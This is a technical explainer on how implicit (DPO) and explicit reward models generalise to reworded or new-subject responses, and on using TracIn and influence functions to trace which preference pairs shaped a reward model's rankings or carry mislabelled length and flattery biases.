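Theorem 2 guarantees that the model reaches its final ranking at some step but gives no estimate of which one. In their chat experiment, Razin and colleagues trained for five passes over 2,000 pairs, or a little over 300 steps, which may be well short of the limit. For a run that stops early, adding up the effects of the individual steps should predict the ranking better than the separator does.

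### Why an implicit model ties on unseen tokens

In the other half of Theorem 2, as in the three-token case, an implicit reward model's accuracy stays at 0.5 on pairs of single tokens that never appeared as training responses. The proof shows why longer training or better hidden representations would not help.

For two single-token responses to the same prompt, the sum in the softmax cancels, which leaves a margin of

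$$m = \beta\,\big\langle \big(U_{y^+} - U_{y^+}^{0}\big) - \big(U_{y^-} - U_{y^-}^{0}\big),\ h_x\big\rangle.$$

Here $U_y$ is the row of the unembedding matrix for token $y$, $U_y^{0}$ is its value before training, and $h_x$ is the hidden representation of the prompt. A row's training gradient is zero unless its token is a chosen or rejected response in some training pair, so the rows of unseen tokens never change. If both responses in a pair are unseen tokens, $U_y - U_y^{0}$ is zero for each, and the model gives them equal rewards.

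The figure of 0.5 comes from how Razin and colleagues count ties, not from random predictions. It also depends on including the reference model in the reward. If the reward were the log-probability alone, the two tokens would usually have different rewards, and the trained model would rank them exactly as the language model did before training. Either way, the preference data doesn't affect the ranking.

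An explicit reward model can do better here, but only if the backbone's representations of the unseen responses are related to the preference. If the representation of every unseen token is unrelated to it, the max-margin separator does no better than chance.

### When the test responses also occur in training

Im and Li (2024), in *Can DPO Learn Diverse Human Values?*, prove that an implicit reward model can generalise well to unseen prompts, which seems to suggest the opposite. Like Razin and colleagues, they train only the unembedding matrix and begin with single-token responses.

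Im and Li model the data as $K$ human values, such as risk aversion. Each value has two clusters of prompts, one of statements that fit the value and one of statements that conflict with it. The clusters are narrow and centred at $b + c_k$ and $b - c_k$, where $b$ is a component all prompts share and the vectors $c_k$ for different values are perpendicular. Every prompt in a cluster has the same single-token chosen response and the same single-token rejected response.

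In continuous time, the margin of a pair $j$ then changes at a rate proportional to

$$\frac{\beta^2}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} g_i\, s_{ij}\, \langle h_{x_i}, h_{x_j}\rangle, \qquad s_{ij} = \big\langle e_{y_i^+} - e_{y_i^-},\ e_{y_j^+} - e_{y_j^-}\big\rangle.$$

The inner product of the prompts' representations measures how similar the prompts are. The factor $s_{ij}$ compares the responses and is 2 if both pairs have the same chosen and the same rejected token, −2 if the tokens have swapped roles, and 0 if all four tokens differ.

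A new statement from a known cluster has a factor of 2 with every training pair in that cluster, and its representation is close to theirs, so training on those pairs raises its margin along with theirs. Training on pairs from the opposite cluster can also raise its margin. Suppose the right answer is "Yes" for statements that fit the value and "No" for those that conflict with it. The factor between the two clusters is then −2, but their representations point in nearly opposite directions once the common component is small enough, so the product is positive.

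Both theorems follow from this formula. Theorem 2 covers test pairs for which $s_{ij}$ is zero against every training pair, so training doesn't change the model's predictions on them. Im and Li's theorem covers test pairs for which $s_{ij}$ is as large as possible against the most similar training prompts. For example, a frozen-backbone implicit model that has learned to prefer "Yes" to "No" can apply that preference to a new statement, but it learns nothing about how to rank "Certainly" and "Nope".

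The size of Im and Li's guarantee is less impressive than its direction. With $Q$ training examples in each cluster, they bound the share of new pairs that the model misranks by

$$2KQ^2 e^{-Q/45}.$$

For ten values and 875 examples per cluster, the bound is about 5.5%, but it can fail. Im and Li limit the probability of failure to $8K\,Q^{9/4}\,e^{-a}$, where $a$ is the smaller of $Q^{3/4}/256$ and an unspecified constant times $\sqrt{Q}$. With ten values, this limit is above 1 until each cluster has at least 160,000 examples, so the theorem gives no guarantee at 875.

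Im and Li's experiments give better support for their analysis. They trained all the weights of a Llama 2 model with DPO on 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 personality traits. The average margin on new statements grew during training, and grew more slowly with more traits, as their analysis predicts.

Real preference data falls between the cases covered by the two theorems. Most words in an unseen chat response also occur in the training responses, but in other contexts and combinations. An implicit model should therefore achieve accuracy above 0.5 on ordinary test data, and the size of the improvement should depend on how much wording the test responses share with the training responses.

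### Agreeing in different words

The agree-or-disagree experiment by Razin and colleagues comes closest to testing Theorem 2, though with short phrases instead of single tokens and with trained backbones. They used 80 prompts for training and 40 for testing, all from Persona, a dataset of statements that express personality traits. The training responses were phrases such as "A truthful reply is yes" (chosen) and "My judgement: never" (rejected). The paraphrased test measured whether the model ranked phrases such as "My response would be certainly" above phrases such as "I lean toward nope".

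Explicit and implicit models both ranked every pair of original phrases correctly, on both training and test prompts. On the paraphrases, accuracy was still 1 for the explicit models, but for the implicit models it was 0.022 on training prompts and 0.019 on test prompts. These figures are averages over four language models and three random seeds.

The implicit accuracy is close to zero, although Theorem 2 gives 0.5. The tie in the theorem requires that no training gradient reaches the test responses. But multi-token phrases share words and contexts with the training phrases, and training the backbone also changes their probabilities, so their margins do move. Razin and colleagues conclude that they move the wrong way because of the token coefficients $\rho$, which can be negative when a response has a similar meaning but different words.

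The reversal may have a more specific cause in the wording of the phrases. Half of the rejected training phrases begin with "My", and so do both paraphrased ways of agreeing. The hidden representation used to predict the first word depends only on the prompt, so it is the same for every response to that prompt. Each step that makes a rejected phrase less likely therefore also tends to make "My" less likely as the first word, which lowers the reward of the paraphrased agreement. Both paraphrased ways of disagreeing begin with "I", which opens none of the training phrases. Repeating the experiment with the openings exchanged would show how much of the reversal comes from this one word. Accuracy on the paraphrases might then be well above zero, but the implicit model's rankings would depend on a superficial cue in either case.

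An extreme result was likely anyway, because two paraphrased ways of agreeing and two of disagreeing make only four possible pairs of phrases. If an implicit model's margin depends mostly on the phrases rather than the prompt, the model will rank each pair the same way for nearly every prompt. The accuracy of 0.019 is therefore closer to one systematic reversal than to dozens of separate errors.

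This experiment also includes the only test of individual rankings predicted in advance. Before training the reward models, Razin and colleagues computed the max-margin separator from the initial language models' representations. Its inner product with the paraphrased pairs' difference vectors was positive for 100% of pairs with instruction-tuned models and about 97% with base models. A frozen-backbone model should eventually misrank the remaining 3%, whose inner products were negative, but the trained explicit models ranked them correctly. Either training stopped before reaching the max-margin limit or the backbone's movement changed the outcome, and the published figures are not enough to tell which.

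### Chat and mathematics

Razin and colleagues also compared the two types on ordinary preference data. They trained reward models from six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on either 2,000 chat pairs from UltraFeedback or 1,000 pairs from RewardMATH, a dataset of correct and incorrect solutions to math problems. Both types fitted their training pairs almost perfectly, so a difference on test data does not come from a worse fit to the training data.

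For the chat-trained models, the token-level shift test used UltraFeedback test responses that were paraphrased or translated into French or Spanish. For the mathematics-trained models, it used the mathematics part of RewardBench. The table gives average accuracies.

| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | Same dataset | 0.752 | 0.646 |
| UltraFeedback | Token-level shift | 0.665 | 0.602 |
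| UltraFeedback | Domain shift (mathematics and code) | 0.621 | 0.720 |
| RewardMATH | Same dataset | 0.971 | 0.972 |
| RewardMATH | Token-level shift | 0.988 | 0.515 |
| RewardMATH | Domain shift (chat and code) | 0.505 | 0.517 |

Explicit models did better under both token-level shifts, as the analysis predicts. On paraphrased chat responses, the explicit model was more accurate in all 18 comparisons between models built on the same language model. A manual check of 40 paraphrases found one that changed the meaning, and an automatic check flagged 9 of 400.

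On chat, however, the explicit models' advantage on reworded responses was already present on the original ones and did not grow, so it does not show that they are more robust to rewording. From the original test responses to the reworded and translated ones, accuracy fell by 8.7 percentage points for the explicit models and 4.4 for the implicit models. For paraphrases alone, the drops were almost equal, at 6.5 and 6.7 points.

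Razin and colleagues argue that even the ordinary test set has a mild token-level shift, because its responses resemble the training responses in meaning but use different words. This is plausible and fits the case between the two theorems. But then the chat experiment has no unshifted test set as a baseline, so any other cause that lowered the implicit models' accuracy on all chat data would produce much the same numbers.

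After training on mathematics, explicit and implicit reward models were both about 97% accurate on held-out RewardMATH pairs. On mathematics pairs from RewardBench, the explicit models kept this accuracy, but the implicit models fell to chance. Implicit models trained on chat scored 0.737 on the same RewardBench pairs, so they judged these solutions better than implicit models trained on mathematics. This could be explained if the mathematics-trained implicit models had learned features of wording that distinguish correct from incorrect solutions in RewardMATH but not in RewardBench.

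Razin and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama model on chat with learning rates from half to five times the usual value, and with $\beta$ from 0.005 to 0.1. With the same Llama model, explicit models that averaged the representations at all positions still did better under token-level shifts than implicit models without a reference model. They ran this comparison to check two simpler explanations for why implicit models do worse, namely that their reward depends on the hidden representations of unfinished responses, which might be misleading, and that it subtracts the reference model's log-probability.

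The training sets were small compared with the 77,000 or more pairs in the experiments on value biases and on NormBT (the loss that reweights pairs by distance). In the value-bias experiments, more preference data narrowed the gap between two backbones, and it might also narrow the gap between the two types of reward model. The test sets had 200 pairs each, so an accuracy of about 0.65 has a standard error of over 3 percentage points. The gap on French translations (0.645 against 0.616) is smaller than that, but the gap on paraphrases (0.687 against 0.579) is about three times as large.

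These experiments also test the analysis only coarsely. They compare the average accuracies of two types of model and don't check predicted changes in reward against measured ones. A different theory that also predicted higher accuracy for explicit models when the wording changes would fit the results equally well.

### The advantage on other subjects

The implicit models' advantage under domain shift is the largest result that the analysis does not explain. The formulas suggest why explicit models should do better when only the wording changes, but not why implicit models should do better when the subject changes. Razin and colleagues leave this question to future work. The next table breaks down the domain-shift results for models trained on chat, including the generative reward models, which answer "Yes" or "No" to a question about the response.

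| Test data | Explicit | Generative | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench mathematics | 0.513 | 0.497 | 0.737 |
| RewardMATH | 0.594 | 0.565 | 0.593 |
| RewardBench code | 0.754 | 0.786 | 0.830 |

The advantage is very large on RewardBench mathematics, moderate on code, and absent on RewardMATH. After training on mathematics, the implicit models also scored higher on code (0.740 against 0.604). On the four chat test sets, both types scored slightly below chance, with the explicit models a little ahead. The overall averages are close (0.505 and 0.517) even though the implicit models did better on code and the explicit models did better on chat.

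The generative models have no new linear head, yet they did as badly on RewardBench mathematics as the explicit models did, so a randomly initialised head is unlikely to be why explicit models do badly there. The implicit models' advantage cannot come directly from the probabilities that the original language model assigned to solutions, because an implicit model's rewards all start at zero. The implicit models must have acquired the advantage while training on chat pairs.

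An implicit model may be better at detecting small differences. Two programs have the same tokens and contexts until they first differ, so the implicit margin comes entirely from the first differing token and what follows. An explicit model has to detect the same difference from the representation at the end of the program, where the two responses may be close together. Nobody seems to have tested this on these models. Sorting the RewardBench pairs by representation distance would show whether the implicit models' advantage is concentrated among the close ones.

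These results mean that the analysis can guide a developer's choice of model only when the new responses will cover familiar subjects in unfamiliar words. In that case, an explicit model is the better choice. If the responses will cover an unfamiliar subject, neither the formula nor the averages show which model is better.

### Is generating harder than judging?

Before the token-level explanation, some researchers attributed the implicit models' weakness to the generation–verification gap: for many tasks, checking an answer is easier than producing one. An implicit reward model is also a language model, and raising the reward of a correct answer means raising its probability. If implicit models must learn to produce correct answers to recognise them, they face a harder task than explicit models.

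Razin and colleagues prove that an implicit reward model can rank correct responses above incorrect ones even when its language model almost never generates them. Their construction multiplies the reference probability of every correct response by $e^{\delta/\beta}$ and rescales all the probabilities to add up to 1. Every correct response then has a reward exactly $\delta$ higher than every incorrect one, but the total probability of the correct responses grows by a factor of at most $e^{\delta/\beta}$. With $\beta = \delta = 0.01$, this factor is about 2.7, so a language model that produced a correct response once in a billion attempts would then do so fewer than three times in a billion, even though its implicit rewards would rank every pair correctly.

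The proof shows that such a model exists but doesn't show that training finds it, and the bound becomes very loose at realistic margins. In the chat experiment, the average training loss was below 0.04, which corresponds to a margin of about 3.2. With $\beta = 0.01$, the factor is then $e^{320}$, so a model built this way would almost always answer correctly unless correct answers were extremely rare initially. Training can reach the same margin without this effect by making the rejected responses less likely instead of the chosen ones more likely, which is common in DPO.

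Razin and colleagues tested what training does in practice using Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a graph that visit every vertex once and return to the start. Checking a proposed route only requires looking up each link, but no one knows an efficient method for finding a Hamiltonian cycle in every graph. The researchers generated random graphs with ten vertices, each with at least one such cycle. The chosen response listed the vertices in an order that forms a cycle, and the rejected response used an order that does not. They trained reward models based on Pythia-1B on 1,000 of these pairs.

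On 200 new graphs, the implicit models judged routes slightly more accurately than the explicit models (0.993 versus 0.980). They had not learned to find routes, though. When the researchers had them write one answer for each training and test graph, none of the answers was a Hamiltonian cycle.

Two details limit what more we can conclude from this. The graphs had about 17 of the 45 possible links, so if the rejected orders were random, about six of the ten links in each would have been missing. Noticing any one missing link would have been enough to reject the order, which makes the judging task easy. A random order also has only about a 1 in 181,000 chance of matching a given cycle, so we would expect zero successes in 1,200 attempts even if training had made correct answers ten times as likely as chance. Neither point makes the rival explanation fit the results, because it requires implicit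 models to judge badly when they cannot generate.

The result also fits the token-level account. Every response in this task consists of the same ten vertex labels and a separator, so the test responses contain no unfamiliar tokens. The task is therefore closer to Im and Li's setting than to that of Theorem 2. The frozen-backbone analysis gives no reason to expect an implicit model to fail in Im and Li's setting.

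The experiment does not rule out that the generation–verification gap contributes to the difference in accuracy between the two types of reward model in chat or mathematics. It also measures only how well reward models rank responses. Razin and colleagues accept that generation–verification gaps may help explain the separate finding that language models trained with DPO often perform worse than those trained by reinforcement learning on an explicit reward model.

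## Can gradient inner products show which training pairs shaped a judgement?

Developers can also use the first-order formula after training, to trace a margin back to the training pairs that moved it. For example, if a reward model misranks an unseen pair, its developer can use the formula to look for the training pairs responsible.

### Adding up a pair's steps

Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, introduced a method called TracIn. It follows the loss on one test example through training and credits each change to the training example used at that step. If every step uses one example, the credits add up exactly to the total fall in the test loss. Measuring the changes directly would mean choosing the test example before training starts, so TracIn estimates each one with the first-order formula. For a training pair A and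 a test pair B, the score is

$$\mathrm{TracIn}(A, B) = \sum_{t:\,A_t = A} \eta_t\, \langle \nabla \ell_B, \nabla \ell_A\rangle = \sum_{t:\,A_t = A} \eta_t\, g_A\, g_B\, K(B, A),$$

where the sum covers the steps that trained on A and every term uses the weights at that step. With batches, each term is divided by the batch size.

Tracing the margin explains a ranking better than tracing the loss, because the loss brings in the factor $g_B$, which makes steps taken after the model has become confident about B hardly count. An implicit reward model starts with a margin of zero on every pair, so to first order the margin scores of all its training pairs add up to its final margin on B.

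In the earlier example, labelers chose the longer reply in nine of the ten training pairs and a kinder but shorter reply in the tenth. After 300 steps, the unseen pair had a margin of −0.1. The table gives each training pair's score, meaning its contribution to that margin.

| Step | Nine pairs together | Tenth pair |
|---|---|---|
| First step | +1.80 | −0.15 |
| Step after the 10th | +0.18 | −0.21 |
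| Step after the 300th | +0.014 | −0.016 |
| Sum over the first 300 steps | +16.8 | −16.9 |

The final margin is a small difference between two large totals, so an error of 1% in either total could change its sign.

Recomputing gradients at every step would mean replaying the whole training run. Garima and colleagues instead use a few checkpoints (copies of the weights saved at different points in training). They multiply the gradient inner product at each checkpoint by the learning rate, then add up the results. In the table, the nine pairs seem twelve times as important as the tenth at the initial weights, but the tenth outweighs them from step 10 onwards, a change that a few checkpoints can miss.

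### Leaving a pair out

Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, instead ask what the model would predict if one example had been missing from the training data. In the ten-pair example, the answers differ greatly from the TracIn scores. Each of the nine similar pairs has a TracIn score of about +1.9, but retraining without one of them lowers the final margin by only about 0.1, because the other eight provide the same training signal. Retraining without all nine lowers the margin by about 9.5. Retraining without the tenth pair raises it from −0.1 to about 7.

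Garima and colleagues argue against the leave-one-out question by pointing to near-copies like these, since each copy can look unimportant even when the copies are influential together. But a developer deciding whether to delete one suspicious pair does need the leave-one-out answer.

Retraining once per pair takes too long, so influence functions estimate the result. They calculate how the minimum of the training loss would move if one pair counted slightly less. For a margin, the estimated effect of leaving A out of $n$ training pairs is

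$$\Delta m(B) \approx -\frac{1}{n}\, g_A\, \nabla m(B)^\top H^{-1}\, \nabla m(A),$$

where $H$ is the Hessian of the average training loss. For a linear head on a frozen backbone, the margin gradients are the difference vectors, and both methods reduce to short formulas:

$$\text{TracIn: } \sum_t \eta_t\, g_A\, \langle d_B, d_A\rangle, \qquad \text{influence function: } -\frac{1}{n}\, g_A\, \langle d_B,\ H^{-1} d_A\rangle,$$

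$$\text{with } H = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i g_i(1-g_i)\, d_i d_i^\top.$$

The inverse Hessian reduces a pair's influence along directions that many other training pairs constrain, and increases it along directions that few constrain. It also cancels the scale of the features. In the earlier example with kindness and length, doubling the length values reversed the effect of a gradient step on the unseen pair. The influence function would not change, because the change in $H^{-1}$ exactly offsets the growth in the difference vectors. This invariance holds only at an exact minimum with no penalty on the weights.

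Suppose ten labelers compare the same two replies, and eight prefer the first. The loss is lowest at a margin of $\log(8/2) = 1.386$.

| Label left out | Predicted change in margin | Actual change |
|---|---|---|
| One of the eight | −0.125 | −0.134 |
| One of the two | +0.500 | +0.693 |

The estimate is close for a typical label and too small for an unusual one, whose removal moves the minimum further.

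If a linear head can rank every training pair correctly, as in the ten-pair example, the loss has no minimum and the formula does not apply. Training also rarely brings a large network to a minimum. The usual remedy is damping, which adds a small constant to the diagonal of $H$ so that the matrix can be inverted.

### Making the calculation affordable

The Hessian has one row and one column for each model weight, so Koh and Liang avoid building it. They solve for the vector $H^{-1}\nabla \ell_B$ using only products of the Hessian with vectors, then take its inner product with each training gradient.

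Restricting the calculation to some of the weights reduces the work further. Garima and colleagues used only the last layer for their larger image classifiers. In an explicit reward model, the last layer is the linear head, so computing the scores requires only stored hidden representations and error factors. However, these scores omit the backbone term of the kernel, and this omission can reverse the sign of an influence. When developers train with LoRA, they can take gradients for the adapter weights alone, which include every weight that training changed except those in any separately trained head.

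Even adapter gradients are large. In *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, Min, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained reward models based on Llama-3-8B with 42 million trainable weights, so one gradient takes up 160 MB and those of 100,000 pairs take up 15.6 TB. They compress the 100,000 gradients to 24.4 GB by shuffling the entries of each gradient in a fixed order, multiplying each entry by a fixed random sign, and adding up the entries within 65,536 bins. In the inner product of two compressed gradients, products of matching entries keep their sign, while all other products get random signs and tend to cancel.

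The method approximates the inverse Hessian with DataInf, an existing technique that averages the inverses of the individual pairs' curvature matrices instead of inverting their average. This leaves only inner products of gradients to compute. Compressing the gradients of 100,000 pairs took 11.1 hours, and computing the influences then took 92 seconds. DataInf without compression took 28.8 hours.

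LESS (Xia and co-authors, 2024), a method for selecting fine-tuning data, accounts for Adam by replacing the training example's gradient with the update Adam would make from it. *Not All Preferences Deserve Gradients* (2026) includes a version of LESS for preference losses among its baselines.

### Finding mislabelled and biased pairs

Measuring a pair's influence on itself can help find wrong labels. A mislabelled example usually has a large error and resembles few others, so training on it mainly lowers its own loss. Garima and colleagues changed 10% of the labels in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, and ranked the training images by self-influence. The top 20% of the TracIn ranking contained more than 80% of the wrong labels, while influence functions and a third method found fewer than half of them in their top 20%.

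Self-influence is likely to work less well for preference pairs, because it equals the learning rate times the squared gradient norm, which also grows with representation distance. In the earlier comparison of two pairs under a linear head, self-influence would flag the wrong pair, because the squared norm was 0.23 for the distant pair that the model ranked correctly and 0.13 for the close pair that it misranked.

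Min and colleagues measured influence on a chosen validation set instead. They took 15,000 pairs from Anthropic's public helpfulness data and switched 6.56% of the labels to favour the longer response. Their validation set contained 2,629 pairs in which labelers had preferred the shorter response. If a training pair raised the loss on this set, they suspected that its label had been switched. In a second experiment, they switched 4.17% of the labels to favour flattering responses and used 171 validation pairs whose chosen responses were less flattering.

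The AUC is the probability that a randomly picked switched pair gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly picked unswitched one. It was 0.800 for length and 0.711 for flattery. The best of four simpler scores, which used the model's confidence or the distance between activations, reached 0.616 for length and 0.585 for flattery.

The length baselines were weak. Every switched pair has a longer chosen response, so flagging all such pairs would give an AUC of about 0.65, judging by how common they are in the data. Influence functions clearly do better, but they produce many false alarms. At the threshold that catches 80% of the switched labels, only about one in seven flagged pairs is switched in the length experiment, and about one in sixteen in the flattery experiment. The scores are therefore more useful for choosing which pairs people should check first than for correcting labels automatically.

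A check on the original labels supports this use. People reviewed the 100 pairs ranked most suspicious using the length validation set and judged 47 of them mislabelled, compared with 13 of 100 random pairs.

Min and colleagues also switched the labels of the most suspicious pairs and retrained. Accuracy rose by up to 14% on validation pairs with short chosen responses and by up to 16% on those with less flattering ones, but fell slightly on pairs of the opposite kind. These gains are probably inflated, because the same validation pairs determined which labels to switch. As few as 50 validation pairs were enough to detect the switched labels, but using pairs from another dataset, HelpSteer2, lowered the AUC to 0.620.

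One simulation used the scores to correct a labeler's standards instead of individual labels. A simulated non-expert labeled 8,218 pairs using the wrong weights for correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, while a simulated expert labeled 432. Fitting new weights to separate the pairs scored as helpful from those scored as harmful raised the non-expert's agreement with the expert by 15.8%. The simulation assumed that both labelers scored each response identically on all four qualities, which real labelers might not do.

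Revel and co-authors (2025) study what reward models learn from a preference dataset without tracing individual pairs. They describe the responses by features, some that labelers meant to reward and some that they did not, and use regression to estimate how strongly the trained model rewards each feature. This can show that a reward model favours an unintended feature, but not which pairs are responsible. Regression could be used to find the bias, and influence scores to find those pairs.

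### Choosing which pairs to train on

If influence scores identify harmful pairs, removing those pairs should improve the reward model. Fein and Aranguiz-Dias (2025), in *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning*, tested this on about 8,500 pairs of short summaries, using Llama-3.2-1B with LoRA and 100 validation pairs. Removing the 10% of pairs with the most harmful influence scores raised test accuracy by 1.5%, which was not statistically significant on 1,000 test pairs. Removing pairs by plain gradient similarity instead, which is the same score without the inverse Hessian, worked about as well as removing pairs at random.

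The results for helpful pairs were clearer. Removing the 30% of pairs that gradient similarity rated most helpful reduced the reward model's accuracy to chance, while removing the 30% that influence functions rated most helpful left it at about 56%. The plain inner product therefore identified the pairs on which the model's accuracy most depended.

Fein and Aranguiz-Dias suggest that curvature matters for detecting harmful pairs but not helpful ones. But they also found that the two methods largely agreed on which pairs were worst, so removing those pairs should have had similar effects. The difference between the methods on harmful pairs may therefore be noise.

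Pairs with middling influence scores can be better training data than pairs with the highest scores. In *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) scored 5,000 UltraFeedback pairs by the inner product of each pair's DPO loss gradient with the average gradient of 3,000 validation pairs. They divided the training pairs into thirds by score and continued DPO on each third. The loss on test pairs rose with the lowest third, fell and then rose with the highest third, and fell steadily only with the middle third.

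They attribute the problem with the highest third to overfitting, in which a few margins grow very large while many others shrink. Gradient size could also contribute. A high score requires a large gradient as well as a helpful direction, so the highest third probably took larger steps at the same learning rate. Repeating the experiment with gradients of equal length would separate the two explanations.

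Computing these scores took about ten hours for Llama-3.2-1B, so Zhang and colleagues looked for substitutes that do not need gradients. One is the pair's loss under the current model minus its loss under a copy trained on the validation set. Its correlation with the influence score reached 0.77 on a small Qwen model. The other is the pair's current implicit margin, which had a correlation of 0.67 on Llama. The second result is surprising because the error factor shrinks as the margin grows. A likely reason is that the margin mostly predicts the sign of the influence, since pairs that the model already ranks correctly tend to agree with the validation pairs and misranked pairs tend to conflict with them.

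Keeping only pairs in the middle range of both substitutes took about five minutes for the same 5,000 pairs. Across four benchmarks, Llama-3.1-8B trained with DPO on the selected 64% of UltraFeedback won an average of 86.6% of comparisons against the model before DPO. Training on all pairs gave 77.8%, and training on a random 64% gave 75.0%. The selected pairs differed between models and overlapped more within a model family than across families, which is consistent with the kernel's dependence on the backbone. However, the win rates measure the quality of generated responses, not how accurately the implicit reward ranks unseen pairs.

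Other selection methods use only part of the first-order formula. *Gradient-Aligned Pair Selection for Personalized Preference Optimization* (2026) takes the difference between two responses' scores on an outside measure of usefulness and multiplies it by the error factor. Its simplest version needs no gradients because it assumes they are orthogonal, so the kernel doesn't affect the selection.

*On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization* (2025) selects prompts for which predicted preferences vary most between responses, because low variance limits how large the training gradient can be. Training on the top 10% of UltraFeedback pairs by this measure gave better results than training on all of them. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) derives a rule for choosing which response pairs to label when the budget is fixed.

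### How far can the scores be trusted?

The first-order approximation predicted loss changes well in a small network, a digit classifier with 240,000 weights. Garima and colleagues compared predicted and actual changes in the loss on 100 test images at individual training steps and found a correlation of 0.978. This supports the formula for single steps with known weights, but scores used in practice also depend on which checkpoints are chosen.

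The choice of checkpoint can change which training examples appear influential. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, scores from an early checkpoint mostly identified mislabelled deer and frogs, while those from a later one gave more weight to trucks, probably because the network learned different classes at different times. In the digit classifier, scores from a single mid-training checkpoint matched the step-by-step scores better than those from the last checkpoint, where most gradients had become small. Garima and colleagues recommend using several checkpoints from periods when the loss is falling quickly. For reward models, that probably means saving checkpoints within the first pass over the data.

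A few examples with large gradients can also dominate the scores. *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models* (2024) notes that TracIn can overestimate the influence of such outliers. Garima and colleagues removed misclassified examples from some of their lists because the same ones appeared as strong influences on many different test examples. Dividing by the gradient lengths solves this problem but removes the error factor, so a pair that the model already ranked confidently counts as much as one that it misranked. Normalised scores can help select data for a future run, but they no longer measure how much a pair changed the model in a past run. Koh and Liang point out that examples with a high loss do have more influence, so removing them from a ranking may hide the true cause of an error.

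The hardest test of these scores is to compare their predictions with the results of retraining. Koh and Liang found a close match for logistic regression, which suggests that influence functions should also work well for a linear head on a frozen backbone if the training loss has a minimum. They also tested a small image network, with only 2,616 weights, that had not finished training. The correlation between predicted and actual changes in loss was 0.86, but they tested only the 100 most influential examples and retrained from the existing weights instead of starting again. Nobody seems to have published a comparable correlation for reward models.

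Such a measurement would be difficult, because leaving out one pair among thousands may change a margin by less than a new random seed does. Removing groups of pairs has an effect that is easier to detect, and experiments by Fein and Aranguiz-Dias and by Zhang and colleagues show that the scores can separate useful groups from less useful ones. But success with groups doesn't validate the score of any single pair. In the ten-pair example, removing the nine similar pairs together has roughly ten times the summed effect of removing each one separately.
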